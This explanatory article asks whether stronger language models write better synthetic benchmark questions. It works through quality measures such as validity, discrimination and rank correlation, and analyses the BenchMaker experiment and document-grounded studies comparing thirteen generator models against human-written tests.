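# Does a stronger model write better test questions? Generator strength and the quality of synthetic benchmarks

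## What a synthetic benchmark is, and how its generator could limit it

A benchmark is a set of questions or tasks, each with a rule for marking the response, that researchers use to compare AI models. In a synthetic benchmark, a language model has written some or all of the questions, and usually the reference answers too. The model that writes them is the generator, and the models being tested are the test-takers. An item is a single question with its reference answer and any answer options. The answer key is the set of reference answers for all the items.

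Generators vary widely in ability and price, so anyone who builds a synthetic benchmark has to decide how good the generator must be. Availability can limit the choice as well as price, since a company testing a new frontier model (one of the most capable models of its day) may have no stronger model to write the test.

### Why models write tests

Tests for language models quickly stop separating the top models. *When AI Benchmarks Plateau* (Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues, 2026) calls a benchmark saturated when the top models score close to the highest level yet observed on it and their scores are statistically indistinguishable. Its saturation index is S = exp(−R²), where R is the gap between the first and fifth models' scores divided by the standard error of that gap, so S approaches 1 as the gap becomes small relative to its standard error. Of the 60 benchmarks examined, 29 had an index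 of 0.7 or more. Keeping test items private made no visible difference, but only four of the 60 benchmarks were private, so the evidence is weak. Expert-curated benchmarks were less saturated than others of similar age. Fully synthetic benchmarks show little saturation so far, but they are too new for anyone to conclude much from that.

Benchmarks become too easy even faster for frontier models. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports scores of 98% on the hardest tier of FrontierMath, a set of research-level mathematics problems, and 99.9% on ARC-AGI-3, a test of reasoning in unfamiliar environments.

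Test items also leak into training data. *Are Large Language Models Truly Smarter Than Humans?* (2026) lists four routes: web crawls pick up the benchmark's own files, blog posts and teaching materials repeat the questions, developers fine-tune on collections that contain similar questions and answers, and some developers add test items on purpose to raise a score. *Benchleaking Is Accelerating* (2026) measured leakage by letting models keep writing after they had answered a test question, then comparing the extra text with the rest of the test. ERNIE-5.5-Flash-Base, a model from the Chinese company Baidu, reproduced 96% of the programming problems in HumanEval with their reference solutions, and 85% of the science questions in OpenBookQA with their answers. Its average score over 20 benchmarks was 85.2, the highest of four models, but fell to 68.6, the lowest of the four, when every leaked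 item was marked wrong. That correction is harsh, since the model might have solved some of those items unaided, but reproducing them is strong evidence that they were in its training data.

Writing replacements by hand takes a lot of people and money. *A benchmark of expert-level academic questions to assess AI capabilities* (2026) describes the largest recent effort, Humanity's Last Exam. Nearly 1,000 experts contributed, with a $500,000 prize pool to attract them. They made more than 70,000 attempts at writing questions. The models of the time failed about 13,000 of these, and expert review reduced those questions to a public set of 2,500. The prizes come to $200 per public question, not counting the reviewers' time. The best model in the first round of tests scored 8.5%. By the time of GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI listed a rival model at 65% with tools allowed.

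Ordinary exams are also expensive to write. Westacott, Badger and colleagues (2023), in *Automated Item Generation*, a study of medical exams, cite an estimate of $1,500 to $2,500 for developing a single item. Yuan, Feng and colleagues (2025), in *LLM-Powered Benchmark Factory*, put the cost of an item from their automatic generator at half a cent. *A Benchmark for LLM's Understanding of Middle School and High School Science* (2026) gives another reason to use models, which is that experts in some fields have written few items.

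Benchmarks written by experts can contain errors too, so wrong answer keys are not unique to synthetic ones. Mathematicians wrote and vetted FrontierMath, yet Epoch AI's *FrontierMath Tier 4 (v2)* records a June 2026 update that addressed errors in 42% of the problems, correcting 135 and removing 12. SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from real software projects, and three engineers had checked each one. OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (2026) describes an audit of 138 tasks that one of its models often failed. At least 59.4% of them had material flaws, mostly tests that rejected working solutions. The rate for the whole set is presumably lower, because the audit picked out suspicious tasks.

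### The stages of a pipeline

"A model wrote the benchmark" usually covers several jobs, and a different model can do each of them.

Creating a synthetic benchmark starts with source material, which may be a document, an existing test, or just the name of a topic. In *BenchBench* (Zheng, Luo and colleagues, 2026), models condense existing human-made tests into "domain cards" that list subtopics, key terms and constraints. The generators then work from these cards without seeing the original questions.

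The next step is to write the questions. A modest model can be enough to produce them in large numbers. *Evaluating Embedding Models and Pipeline Optimization for AI Search Quality* (2025) used Mistral 8×7B, a locally hosted open model, to write one question for each of 11,975 passages. The questions were meant to test search engines, so they needed no separate answer key, since the correct result for each question is the passage it came from.

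Most benchmarks need an answer key. Yuan and colleagues have the generator write a question, then a rationale, then the answer options, and finally the label of the correct option. *RAVEL* (2026), a benchmark of writing tasks, starts with the answers instead. It uses professional human texts as reference answers and has models write instructions to which those texts would be a good response.

Filtering removes bad items. In *AgentAtlas* (2026), Claude Opus 4.7 writes the items and their keys, and then the same model and a smaller one each vote to keep, revise or discard each item. *InfoSynth* (2026) generates programming problems and runs the code to check them. *HeurekaBench* (2026) discards every multiple-choice question that two other models both answer correctly, to remove questions a model could answer without doing the research task. This kind of filter also keeps items with wrong keys,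 because good models that answer them correctly are marked wrong. After filtering, HeurekaBench manually checks the questions against the scientific findings behind them.

The last step is scoring. A program scores multiple-choice answers by comparing letters, while a judge model often scores open answers. In BenchBench, the judge was Gemini 2.5 Pro, which scored about 22% of the responses and was neither a generator nor a test-taker.

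Researchers testing generator strength therefore have to specify which of these jobs they gave to a different model. If a weak model writes the questions and a strong one discards half of them, the quality of the remaining questions depends partly on the strong model.

### How to measure the quality of a test

Validity comes before the other qualities. A valid item is clear, has an answer, and has the right answer in its key; Yuan and colleagues call this faithfulness. Researchers estimate it by having people or a judge model inspect the items. Zheng and colleagues report the share of each generator's items that fail their checks. A test made of valid items may still lack construct validity, the psychologists' term for whether a test measures the ability named in its title. *Measuring what Matters* (2025), a review of 445 benchmarks, found gaps in construct validity and little use of statistical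 tests.

Difficulty is the share of test-takers that get a valid item wrong. If c of N test-takers answer correctly, then

p = c / N, and difficulty = 1 − p.

Examiners in medicine call p the item's facility. Zheng and colleagues label p "difficulty", so a high number in their tables means an easy item. The word "valid" in the definition matters because an item with a wrong answer key also has many answers marked wrong.

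Discrimination is how well success on one item goes with success on the rest of the test. The usual measure is the point-biserial correlation:

r = ((M₁ − M₀) / s) × √(p(1 − p))

Here M₁ is the average score on the remaining items among test-takers who got this item right, M₀ is the same average among those who got it wrong, and s is the standard deviation of those remaining scores over all test-takers. A value near zero means the item barely separates stronger test-takers from weaker ones. A negative value means weaker test-takers do better on it than stronger ones, often because the answer key is faulty. Westacott and colleagues reviewed items with negative values or very few correct responses and found two items that each had two correct answers.

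Diversity is how much the items differ from one another. Yuan and colleagues measure it in vocabulary, in the meaning of the questions (as the distance between numerical representations of the text), and in the knowledge tested. For knowledge, they compare two items by counting how many models get one right and the other wrong. If the same models pass and fail both items, the second probably adds little.

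Rank agreement is how closely the benchmark orders the test-takers as a trusted reference does, typically a respected human-made test. Spearman's correlation compares the two orders. With n test-takers, no ties, and D the difference between a test-taker's two ranks,

ρ = 1 − 6ΣD² / (n(n² − 1)).

This rank correlation is 1 for identical orders and −1 for reversed ones. Some experiments instead use Kendall's τ, which is the number of pairs of test-takers that both rankings put in the same order, minus the number they put in opposite orders, divided by the total number of pairs. Others use Pearson's correlation, which is calculated from the scores themselves.

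An invented example shows why an average score is not enough. Generators X and Y each write ten items, and the same five test-takers take both tests.

| Test-taker | Rank on the trusted reference | Correct on X's test | Correct on Y's test |
|---|---|---|---|
| A | 1 | 9 | 6 |
| B | 2 | 8 | 9 |
| C | 3 | 6 | 3 |
| D | 4 | 4 | 8 |
| E | 5 | 3 | 4 |

The average score on both tests is 6 out of 10, so the average item difficulty is 0.4. X's test puts the five in the reference order, so ρ = 1. Y's test puts them in the order B, D, A, E, C. The rank differences for A to E are 2, 1, 2, 2 and 1. Their squares add up to 14, so ρ = 1 − 84/120 = 0.3. Kendall's τ is 0.2, since six of the ten pairs keep their order and four are reversed.

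Discrimination would not have revealed the problem with Y's test either. Suppose only A, B and C solve an item on X's test. Without that item, the five scores are 8, 7, 5, 4 and 3, which gives M₁ = 6.67, M₀ = 3.5, s = 1.85 and r = 0.84, a very good value. If only B, D and A solve an item on Y's test, the remaining scores are the same five numbers for different test-takers, so r is again 0.84. Discrimination compares an item with the rest of its own test, so a test that consistently measures the wrong thing can still do well on it. Rank agreement compares the test with an outside reference, so it is only as good as that reference.

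ρ is also more sensitive to small changes in ranking when there are fewer test-takers. Swapping two neighbours in the ranking lowers ρ from 1 to 0.9 with five test-takers, and to about 0.99 with ten. A difference of a few hundredths between two generators may be caused by a single swap between closely matched models.

### What "weaker" can mean

A generator can be weak because it is small, meaning that it has few parameters, the numerical values a model learns in training. The number of parameters largely determines what a model costs to run and whether it fits on its owner's machines. A generator can also be weak because a better model exists at the time, whatever the size of either. Or it can be weaker than the test-taker, which depends on which model is taking the test.

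A generator can be strong by one measure and weak by another. A small model from this year may beat a large one from two years ago. A frontier model is by definition close to the best, but when it writes a test for its own successor, it is probably weaker than the test-taker. The test also stays the same as new models are released, so even a benchmark whose generator was stronger than every test-taker at release will eventually be used to test models stronger than its generator.

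A model's strength also varies by task. In the scores that OpenAI published with GPT-6 Astra, Google's Gemini 3.8 Flash is within a point of Astra on one software engineering benchmark, DeepSWE, but 39 points behind it on another, Terminal-Bench 4.0. Whether Flash is the weaker generator would therefore depend on the kind of item it had to write.

So a result about one kind of weakness may not hold for the others. Suppose a small generator ranks twelve test-takers as accurately as a large one does. If both generators are more capable than all twelve, the finding is a good reason to save money by using the small generator to test similar models. It is not evidence that either generator could test a model more capable than itself.

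### Two opposed expectations

One expectation is that a model cannot write questions about material it does not understand, or cannot supply the correct answers to them. A generator working at the edge of its knowledge would make mistakes in the answer key. It would also struggle to write plausible wrong options, because that requires knowing how a competent solver goes wrong. The damage would be worst where the test matters most, in measuring models better than the generator, because they would lose marks for correct answers when the key is wrong. The generator may also gain marks for repeating its own errors if it takes the test.

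The medical study offers a small illustration from outside language models. Its generator was a template program that swapped details in existing exam questions, such as a patient's age or symptoms, in ways that doctors expected to make no difference. Among 46 question templates, 21 had versions whose facility differed by 0.15 or more. In a question about diagnosing a chronic lung disease, versions in which the patient had "lost 2 kg in weight" were harder than versions with a steady weight, and more students ordered a scan that would make sense for suspected cancer. The program had no means of knowing what weight loss suggests to a medical student. (Different schools sat different versions, so some of the gaps may lie in the students.)

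The opposite expectation is that asking is easier than answering if the generator starts with something the test-takers lack. For example, anyone with a computer can multiply two large primes and ask for the factors of the product. *AutoBencher* (2024) calls this advantage privileged information, and its design relies on the claim that it lets a generator write harder questions than it could unaided. For factual questions, the generator reads retrieved articles. For mathematics, it writes a Python program along with the question and uses the program's output as the answer key, while the test-takers must answer without running code. In RAVEL's reverse construction, the advantage is the known answer.

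The same advantage appears in scoring. *Graders should cheat* (2025) gave judge models extra material, such as a reference answer or a rating guideline. On one set of image questions, this more than doubled the correlation between the judges' ratings and human ratings.

The oldest support for this expectation comes from rule-based programs. *Automatic- and Transformer-Based Automatic Item Generation* reviews programs that produce number series, figure puzzles and similar items from rules that psychologists wrote in advance. The difficulty that the rules predicted correlated at 0.89 to 0.96 with the difficulty that people experienced. The programs have no understanding of their own and rely on what people built into the rules.

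Giving the generator privileged information, such as a source text, mainly helps keep the answer key correct. A question with a correct key can still be trivial or ask about a detail that nobody has reason to know, and the generator has to use its own judgement to avoid both. For some tests, the generator gets no privileged information, as when AutoBencher's generator writes harmful requests to see whether test-takers refuse them.

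The two expectations lead to different predictions when a stronger model replaces the generator and the rest of the pipeline stays the same. If the generator's understanding limits quality, validity and rank agreement should improve with each stronger generator, especially on items the previous one could not have solved. If quality depends mostly on the starting material, the choice of generator should matter little once a model can read the document or write the program, but much more when it has only a topic to work from.

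## BenchMaker: a small model against a large one in the same pipeline

Yuan and colleagues ran an early experiment that is directly relevant to these predictions. Their question generator, BenchMaker, is a fixed series of prompts that works with any language model. In February 2025 they reported results with GPT-4o, OpenAI's flagship of 2024; GPT-4o mini, a much cheaper OpenAI model; and Claude 3.5 Haiku, a small model from Anthropic.

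BenchMaker works only from a short description of the ability to be tested, with no source document or existing test. A stronger generator should make the most difference in this case.

### How BenchMaker writes an item

In direct prompting, the model receives the description and a difficulty level, from 1 (the first years of school) to 10 (the best humans or beyond), and writes a multiple-choice item with a rationale for the answer. BenchMaker adds several steps to this.

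Two of them make the items more varied. The model first lists attributes with possible values, and each prompt includes a random selection of these. A geometry test, for instance, might have the attribute "shape" with the values triangle, circle and prism (an invented example). The model also writes five candidates for each item, and BenchMaker keeps the one whose vocabulary differs most from the example items in the prompt.

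The next two steps deal with errors. In stepwise self-correction, the model checks each part of the item right after writing it and starts again if it finds a mistake. Yuan and colleagues also tried having the model judge and revise finished items, which helped slightly in mathematics and hardly at all in general knowledge.

The model then answers each of its own questions several times, and BenchMaker compares the most common answer with the key. If they differ, the model compares the two rationales and decides which is right. This can correct an occasional error in the key, but it can't catch a mistake the model makes consistently, because the repeated answers will then match the wrong key.

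The same answers also supply a difficulty label. If the model answers a question T times, the label is

β = (number of answers that disagree with the key) / T.

This worked much better than asking the model for a given difficulty level. On items modelled on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test covering many academic subjects, the requested level correlated at only 0.021 with the error rate of actual test-takers. The model's ratings of its finished items correlated at 0.089, and β at 0.415.

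Finally, BenchMaker uses hard items as examples for generating harder ones. It picks eight at random from the 16 items with the highest β, shows them to the model and asks for a more difficult item. An item's score drops slightly each time it serves as an example, so that the same few items don't shape the whole test. The model also receives strategies it wrote earlier for making questions harder, such as requiring more reasoning steps.

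### Changing the model and changing the procedure

Yuan and colleagues compared the generators using MATH, a human-made set of competition problems. BenchMaker generated 500 items for each of MATH's seven subjects. They gave twelve test-takers both the generated test and the human one, then calculated the Pearson correlation between the two sets of scores. They repeated each experiment three times and averaged the results.

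They also added the pipeline's steps one at a time with GPT-4o mini, so readers can compare the effect of the pipeline with the effect of the generator. In the table, each row marked with a plus sign includes all the steps above it. The validity score comes from a judge model, with the human benchmark fixed at 1.

| Generator and procedure | Validity score | Error rate on the hardest fifth | Correlation with MATH | Cost per item |
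|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o mini, direct prompting | 0.665 | 0.635 | 0.687 | $0.002 |
| + random attributes | 0.611 | 0.659 | 0.759 | $0.002 |
| + choice among five candidates | 0.623 | 0.628 | 0.778 | $0.003 |
| + stepwise self-correction | 0.924 | 0.557 | 0.803 | $0.003 |
| + repeated answering | 1.019 | 0.515 | 0.838 | $0.004 |
| + hard items as seeds | 0.994 | 0.683 | 0.882 | $0.005 |
| + difficulty strategies (full BenchMaker) | 0.930 | 0.768 | 0.935 | $0.005 |
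| GPT-4o, full BenchMaker | 0.918 | 0.779 | 0.941 | $0.084 |
| Claude 3.5 Haiku, full BenchMaker | 0.902 | 0.775 | 0.912 | $0.026 |

GPT-4o cost about 17 times as much as GPT-4o mini and raised the correlation by 0.006. Claude 3.5 Haiku cost five times as much as GPT-4o mini and did slightly worse. The pipeline raised GPT-4o mini's correlation by 0.248 and cost an extra $0.003 per item.

The two steps that correct errors added 0.060, only about a quarter of that gain. The two diversity steps added 0.091 and the two difficulty steps added 0.097. The split might be different if the steps came in another order. The validity score peaked at 1.019, when the correlation was still 0.838. So a test with a mostly correct answer key can still rank models less well than a harder, more varied test with more mistakes.

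When the two correction steps were added, the error rate on the hardest fifth of items fell from 0.628 to 0.515. Yuan and colleagues suspect that it fell because wrong answer keys had been corrected. The difficulty steps then raised the error rate to 0.768, but the validity score fell from 1.019 to 0.930. One likely reason is that β is high both for hard items and for items with wrong keys, so some of the seeds for "harder" items were probably faulty.

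In this pipeline, the generator writes the items, checks them, answers them and settles the conflicts. Replacing GPT-4o mini with GPT-4o therefore upgraded the checker along with the writer, which makes it more striking that the improvement was tiny. However, Yuan and colleagues give no result for GPT-4o with direct prompting, so it is unclear whether the pipeline made up for a weakness of the smaller model or the two models would have been just as close without the extra steps. The experiment supports using the cheap model with this pipeline, but doesn't show whether it is a good choice without it.

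### How far to trust the scores

Alibaba's Qwen-Plus model judged the validity of the questions. Yuan and colleagues first tested it on the original MATH problems, which they assumed were all correct, and found that its ratings fell as its analysis got longer. Harder questions led to longer analyses, so the judge was in effect marking questions down for being hard. They removed this effect with a regression, then rescaled the scores so that the human benchmark scored 1. A generated test can therefore score above 1, and a score of 0.930 doesn't mean that 93% of the items are valid.

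Yuan and colleagues measured validity more directly by checking 80 random items by hand. They found six faulty items (7.5%). Three had the wrong answer in the key and three had no correct option. Because the sample is small, the true rate could be anywhere from about 3% to 16%. The judge flagged five of the 80 items, including only three of the six faulty ones. Yuan and colleagues don't break the hand-check results down by generator, so the judge's assessments are the only evidence that GPT-4o's items were no more valid than GPT-4o mini's.

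The paper's sample items also suggest that the judge can be lenient. In one, modelled on the everyday reasoning test HellaSwag, a man wins an award for volunteering and forgets to thank his sister, who organised the event. The test-taker must choose her most likely reply from four options, and in all four she congratulates him and then complains that nobody noticed her part. The key gives the third option, but it is hard to see why the other three are wrong. BenchMaker's HellaSwag items scored 1.032 for validity, above the human benchmark.

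The human benchmark also contains errors. *Auditing LLM Benchmarks with Item Response Theory* (2026) found that faulty answer keys in MMLU-Pro had carried over unchanged into later benchmarks built from it. The version of MATH in this experiment was only partly written by humans. The original problems have no answer options, so Yuan and colleagues collected wrong answers from four models and used the most frequent as the wrong options. Three of those models were the generators being compared, and the fourth, GPT-3.5 Turbo, was one of the 12 test-takers.

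The correlations are reported to three decimal places but are less precise than that. For a correlation of 0.935 over 12 test-takers, the usual approximation gives a 95% interval of about 0.78 to 0.98. All three generators fall well inside it, while direct prompting, at 0.687, falls outside. Because the same 12 models took every test, this interval overstates the uncertainty when comparing the generators with each other, but a gap of 0.006 is still too small to mean much. Perlitz, Gera and colleagues (2024), in *Do These LLM Benchmarks Agree?*, compared more than 40 established benchmarks and found that the agreement between two of them depends heavily on which models are included. For one pair, Kendall's τ ranged from about 0.65 to 0.99. They recommend choosing models at random and using at least ten, a minimum that BenchMaker's experiment meets.

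They also found that agreement is lower among models of similar strength than among models of widely varying strength. BenchMaker's test-takers ranged from Vicuna-7B, an early open chatbot, to Qwen-Plus, and ten of the 12 had roughly seven billion parameters or fewer. Such a mixed group isn't very hard to rank, as even direct prompting reached 0.850 on MMLU-Pro. Most of the test-takers were also clearly weaker than GPT-4o mini, so the result may not hold for test-takers stronger than the generator.

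All three generators date from 2024, when all three reference tests were already public, so the generators may have seen MATH in training. Yuan and colleagues argue that the generators didn't simply copy MMLU-Pro, since their descriptions never mention that test and the generated items use noticeably different words. That doesn't rule out subtler influence. The test-takers may also have seen the reference tests, which would distort the ranking that BenchMaker is supposed to match.

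### Do faulty items affect the ranking?

If 7.5% of the items are faulty, can the ranking still be trusted? Yuan and colleagues argue that random faults don't affect its statistical significance. Suppose a share K of the items is faulty, and two models, A and B, both score p on those items. Let a and b be their accuracies on the sound items. Their observed accuracies are then

ā = (1 − K)a + Kp and b̄ = (1 − K)b + Kp.

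Subtracting one from the other removes p:

ā − b̄ = (1 − K)(a − b).

The true gap is therefore the observed gap divided by (1 − K). The correction stretches the standard error of the gap by the same factor, so K cancels when one is divided by the other:

z = (ā − b̄)√N / √(ā(1 − ā) + b̄(1 − b̄)),

where N is the number of items. A z above 1.96 is significant at the usual 5% level. (Yuan and colleagues then give 1 − Φ(z) as the probability that A is really better, where Φ is the cumulative normal distribution. This is a slip. That expression is the p-value, which gets smaller as the evidence for A gets stronger.)

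The algebra is right for a gap already observed, but faulty items make the observed gap smaller. Suppose two models have true accuracies of 60% and 55% on a test of 1,000 items. If all the items are sound, the expected z is 2.26, which is significant. If 30% are faulty and both models get a quarter of those right, the observed accuracies become 49.5% and 46%, and the expected z drops to 1.57, so the same difference in ability would usually go undetected.

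More items can make up for this. In the sample-size formula that Miller (2024), in *Adding Error Bars to Evals*, derives, the number of items needed is proportional to 1/δ², where δ is the gap to be detected. Faulty items shrink δ by (1 − K), so the test needs about

1 / (1 − K)²

times as many items. At BenchMaker's 7.5% the factor is 1.17. At 30% it is about 2. To detect the gap between 60% and 55% four times out of five, a flawless test needs about 1,530 items, a test with 7.5% faulty items about 1,810, and one with 30% about 3,190. (The last two are slightly above what the factor gives, because the scores also move closer to 50%, where they vary more.)

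Some of this loss can be recovered without adding items. The formula for z treats the two scores as if they came from separate tests, but both models answered the same questions. Miller and *Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (2025) both recommend analyzing the difference between the two models' scores on each item. If the two models' scores have equal standard errors and a correlation of 0.5 across items, this halves the number of items needed, which roughly offsets the effect of 30% faulty items.

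BenchMaker's use of seeds, by contrast, probably increases the standard error. Both formulas assume independent items, but an item modelled on eight earlier ones is likely to resemble them. On an existing reading test with many questions about each passage, Miller found that accounting for this grouping tripled the standard error. BenchMaker's items don't fall into clear groups, so the effect may be much smaller, but 500 of them probably carry less information than 500 unrelated questions.

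The whole argument also depends on A and B scoring equally on faulty items, and they may not. In *Pervasive Label Errors in Test Sets Destabilize Machine Learning Benchmarks*, Northcutt, Athalye and Mueller (2021) found that larger image classifiers matched wrong labels more often than smaller ones. Adding more items doesn't reduce that kind of error.

### What a valid item costs

BenchMaker's prices cover generation only. If a person then reviews every item and throws out the faulty ones, the cost of each valid item is

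C = (g + r) / v,

where g is the cost of generating an item, r the cost of reviewing it and v the share that are valid.

The following illustrative figures use the real generation prices of $0.005 for GPT-4o mini and $0.084 for GPT-4o, and the 7.5% fault rate for GPT-4o mini. The assumed inputs are the review costs, at $60 an hour, and a reviewer who catches every fault. The last column gives the validity GPT-4o would need for its valid items to cost the same as GPT-4o mini's.

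| Review per item | Cost per valid item with GPT-4o mini | Validity at which GPT-4o breaks even |
|---|---|---|
| 30 seconds ($0.50) | $0.55 | impossible |
| 5 minutes ($5) | $5.41 | 94.0% |
| 50 minutes ($50) | $54.06 | 92.6% |

With a five-minute review, the larger model is worth its higher price if its items are valid just 1.5 percentage points more often, because the reviewer's time is nearly the whole cost and every faulty item wastes some of it. If review costs less than about 97 cents an item, GPT-4o isn't worth its higher price even if every item is valid. As review becomes more careful, the generator's price matters less and a small difference in validity is worth more. The judge found no such difference in BenchMaker's results.

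Without any review, faulty items stay in the test, and the remedy is to write more items. Matching 1,000 flawless items would take about 1,170 from GPT-4o mini, which would cost roughly $6, compared with $84 for 1,000 from GPT-4o. Even at a fault rate of 30%, the GPT-4o mini items would cost only about $10. But every test-taker would then have to answer twice as many questions, and if the test-takers are expensive to run, the extra answers could easily cost more than the cheaper generator saved.

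Generation costs much more for some other kinds of item. In *BenchMeUp*, Bouzenia and Pradel (2026) had AI agents build software engineering tasks, each with a working environment in which to run the code. The agents built 198 of the 200 tasks requested, at an average of $0.79 and 36 minutes each. Bouzenia and Pradel note that validity beyond successful execution still needs checking. If a stronger model cost 17 times as much, as GPT-4o did in BenchMaker, a task would cost about $13. With a five-minute review, a stronger model whose tasks were all valid would be worth its price only if fewer than about 32% of the cheaper model's tasks were valid. With an hour's review, which is probably more realistic for software, the threshold rises to 83%.

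## Many generators given the same documents

BenchMaker's generators had no source text, but many people who need a benchmark can supply it. A hospital may want to know which model handles its guidelines best, or a software company which model handles its manuals best. They can give the generator these documents and require it to draw both the question and the answer from them. This approach, called document grounding, should give a weaker generator its best chance of matching a stronger one. Two studies from 2025 each gave all their generators the same documents, with 13 generators in one study and 26 in the other.

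### From a document to a test

*Grounding Generative Evaluations of Language Models in Unsupervised Document Corpora* (Majurski and Matuszek, 2025) describes a simple procedure in which a program converts the document to plain text and splits it into chunks, one per section. Splitting spreads the questions over the text, though current models could often read the whole document at once. The generator reads each chunk and lists topics an expert should know. For each topic, it then writes one question, the correct answer and an explanation of that answer, plus three wrong options if the test is multiple choice. The explanation is meant to make errors in the answer key less likely and never appears in the test. In a trial on a review article about robotic hands, roughly 30 chunks gave 210 questions.

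Shashidhar, Fourrier and colleagues (2025), in *Yourbench*, require the generator to quote the passages that support each answer. A program then looks for each quotation in the document, allowing for small differences in wording, and discards items whose quotations match poorly. Hugging Face's *Dynamic Evaluation Set Generation with Large Language Models*, the current release of the YourBench software, includes this citation score and a step that removes duplicate questions. The check needs no second language model, but it catches only invented quotations. An item can still pass if its quotation is real but doesn't support the answer, or if its question is too easy to be useful.

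Grounding should reduce the need for a strong generator because the text is privileged information, like the articles that AutoBencher's generator reads. One passage that Majurski and Matuszek used says that French ships defended the fortress of Louisbourg in 1757. From this, Llama 3.3 70B, an open model from Meta, wrote a question asking for the year of the naval defence, with the options 1755, 1756, 1757 and 1758. The test-takers had to remember the date, but the generator only had to find it in the passage, so a model that had never heard of Louisbourg could have written the same question with the same correct key.

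Even when given the document, the generator has to word the question so that it makes sense to someone who hasn't read the passage. It also has to invent wrong options, which the document doesn't contain, and avoid mixing in information from its training.

Some stages of a pipeline may therefore tolerate a weak model better than others. *Benchmarking the Benchmarks* (2026) used an existing pipeline to generate tests for conversational agents and replaced the model at selected stages. Weaker models could extract policies and write the task descriptions and expected behaviours, but the last construction stages needed a stronger model to finish reliably. (The purpose of that experiment was to produce good and bad benchmarks for trying out quality measures, so it took for granted that stronger generators write better tests.)

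### Thirteen generators and twelve sets of human questions

Majurski and Matuszek needed documents that already had human questions to compare with the generated ones, so they used 12 existing question-answering datasets. Most of these pair a short passage with a question and answer. SQuAD 2.0, for example, uses encyclopedia passages, PubMedQA uses abstracts of biomedical papers, and SecQA draws on a computer security textbook. The researchers picked 100 passages at random from each dataset.

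Many of the human-written questions, such as "What day was the game played on?", make sense only next to their passage. Llama 4 Maverick, a larger and newer Meta model, rewrote them to stand alone and added wrong answer options. The human test is therefore partly model-written, like the multiple-choice version of MATH in the BenchMaker experiment.

The 13 generators ranged from Llama 3.2 3B, with three billion parameters, to GPT-4.1, OpenAI's main general-purpose model in spring 2025. Each one extracted its own topics and wrote its own questions. The test-takers answered the generated and human questions without seeing the passages, and Majurski and Matuszek compared how the two sets of questions ranked them. They also mixed questions from five generators into a pooled test. The table gives Spearman's ρ between each generated test and the human one.

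| Generator | Multiple choice, 12 datasets | Open-ended, 12 datasets | Multiple choice, 6 datasets | Open-ended, 6 datasets |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.2 3B | 0.25 | 0.42 | 0.61 | 0.71 |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 0.89 | 0.48 | 0.80 | 0.73 |
| Llama 3.3 70B | 0.86 | 0.47 | 0.96 | 0.88 |
| Llama 4 Maverick | 0.92 | 0.68 | 0.97 | 0.96 |
| Gemma 3 4B | 0.55 | 0.73 | 0.64 | 0.92 |
| Gemma 3 12B | 0.74 | 0.50 | 0.89 | 0.82 |
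| Gemma 3 27B | 0.88 | 0.85 | 0.96 | 0.95 |
| GPT-4.1 mini | 0.75 | 0.46 | 0.56 | 0.84 |
| GPT-4.1 | 0.80 | 0.43 | 0.92 | 0.85 |
| o4-mini | 0.82 | 0.55 | 0.93 | 0.79 |
| Phi-4 (14B) | 0.60 | 0.47 | 0.70 | 0.18 |
| Qwen 2.5 7B | 0.43 | 0.61 | 0.73 | 0.89 |
| Qwen 3 235B | 0.79 | 0.55 | – | – |
| Pool of five generators | 0.91 | 0.61 | 0.97 | 0.92 |

The six-dataset results come from an appendix. They differ from the 12-dataset results in the number of test-takers as well as the choice of documents. The six-dataset values are consistent with 15 test-takers for multiple choice and 14 for open-ended questions, while the 12-dataset values are consistent with 13.

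The 8B Meta model's score of 0.89 in the first column looks like a lucky draw. In that column, the 3B model fails and models many times larger than the 8B are hardly better than it, which suggests a sharp threshold, but the other results don't support one. On the six datasets, agreement climbs from 0.61 to 0.80 to 0.96 and then levels off. Majurski and Matuszek also calculated Pearson's correlation from the accuracies, with one data point for each combination of test-taker and dataset, so this measure depends on how hard each dataset is as well as on which test-taker does best. On this measure the 8B model scored 0.55, almost the same as the 3B model's 0.54, while the 70B model scored 0.68 and Maverick 0.82.

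Google's Gemma models are more consistent. On multiple-choice questions, their agreement with the human ranking rises with each step in size on both datasets. Above about 27 billion parameters, a stronger generator brings no visible benefit. Gemma 3 27B, which fits on a single data-centre graphics card, and Maverick both had higher agreement with the human ranking than GPT-4.1 in all four columns.

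Parameter count is a poor guide to how well models from different families write questions. Microsoft's Phi-4 is slightly larger than Gemma 3 12B but did worse in every column. GPT-4.1 mini did worse than the 3B Llama on the six-dataset multiple-choice test, although it is far better at answering questions.

Maverick's lead should be treated with some caution, because Maverick also rewrote the human questions and rated the quality of the generated ones. Majurski and Matuszek repeated the rewriting on the six datasets with Gemma 3 27B and o4-mini, a small reasoning model from OpenAI. Maverick's multiple-choice agreement stayed between 0.95 and 0.98 and was highest when o4-mini rewrote the questions, so Maverick's role in the rewriting probably doesn't explain its result.

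Price is a weak reason to choose a small generator here. GPT-4.1, the most expensive model in the experiment, cost about $16 for an average run, and generation accounted for roughly half of that. Confidentiality may be a better reason. Hugging Face includes an example configuration that runs YourBench on local models, so that private documents never leave their owner's machines, and those machines may only be able to run a small model.

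### Open-ended questions put the generators in a different order

Majurski and Matuszek's figures suggest that a model's skill at writing multiple-choice questions is a weak guide to its skill at writing open-ended ones, although they write that models good at the first are also good at the second. On the 12 datasets, Gemma 3 4B ranked eleventh of the 13 generators for multiple choice and second for open-ended questions. Qwen 2.5 7B, a small model from Alibaba, rose from twelfth to fourth, and GPT-4.1 fell from sixth to twelfth. The Spearman correlation between the two rankings is about 0.25. On the six datasets it is about 0.5, so the rankings still differ considerably.

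Small models may have trouble writing wrong options, which open-ended questions don't need. This would explain why the two small models moved up, but not why Llama 3.2 3B came last in both formats on the 12 datasets.

Scoring is also less reliable, because the judge model is given only the question, the reference answer and the response. Majurski and Matuszek give the example of a question about a connected mathematical space that becomes totally disconnected when one point is removed. The question describes this property and asks what it implies. The reference answer is that it highlights the crucial role of a single point in keeping the space connected, which repeats the question. The judge accepted the response that removing a single point can have drastic consequences for the space. A test-taker could get this item right without knowing any topology.

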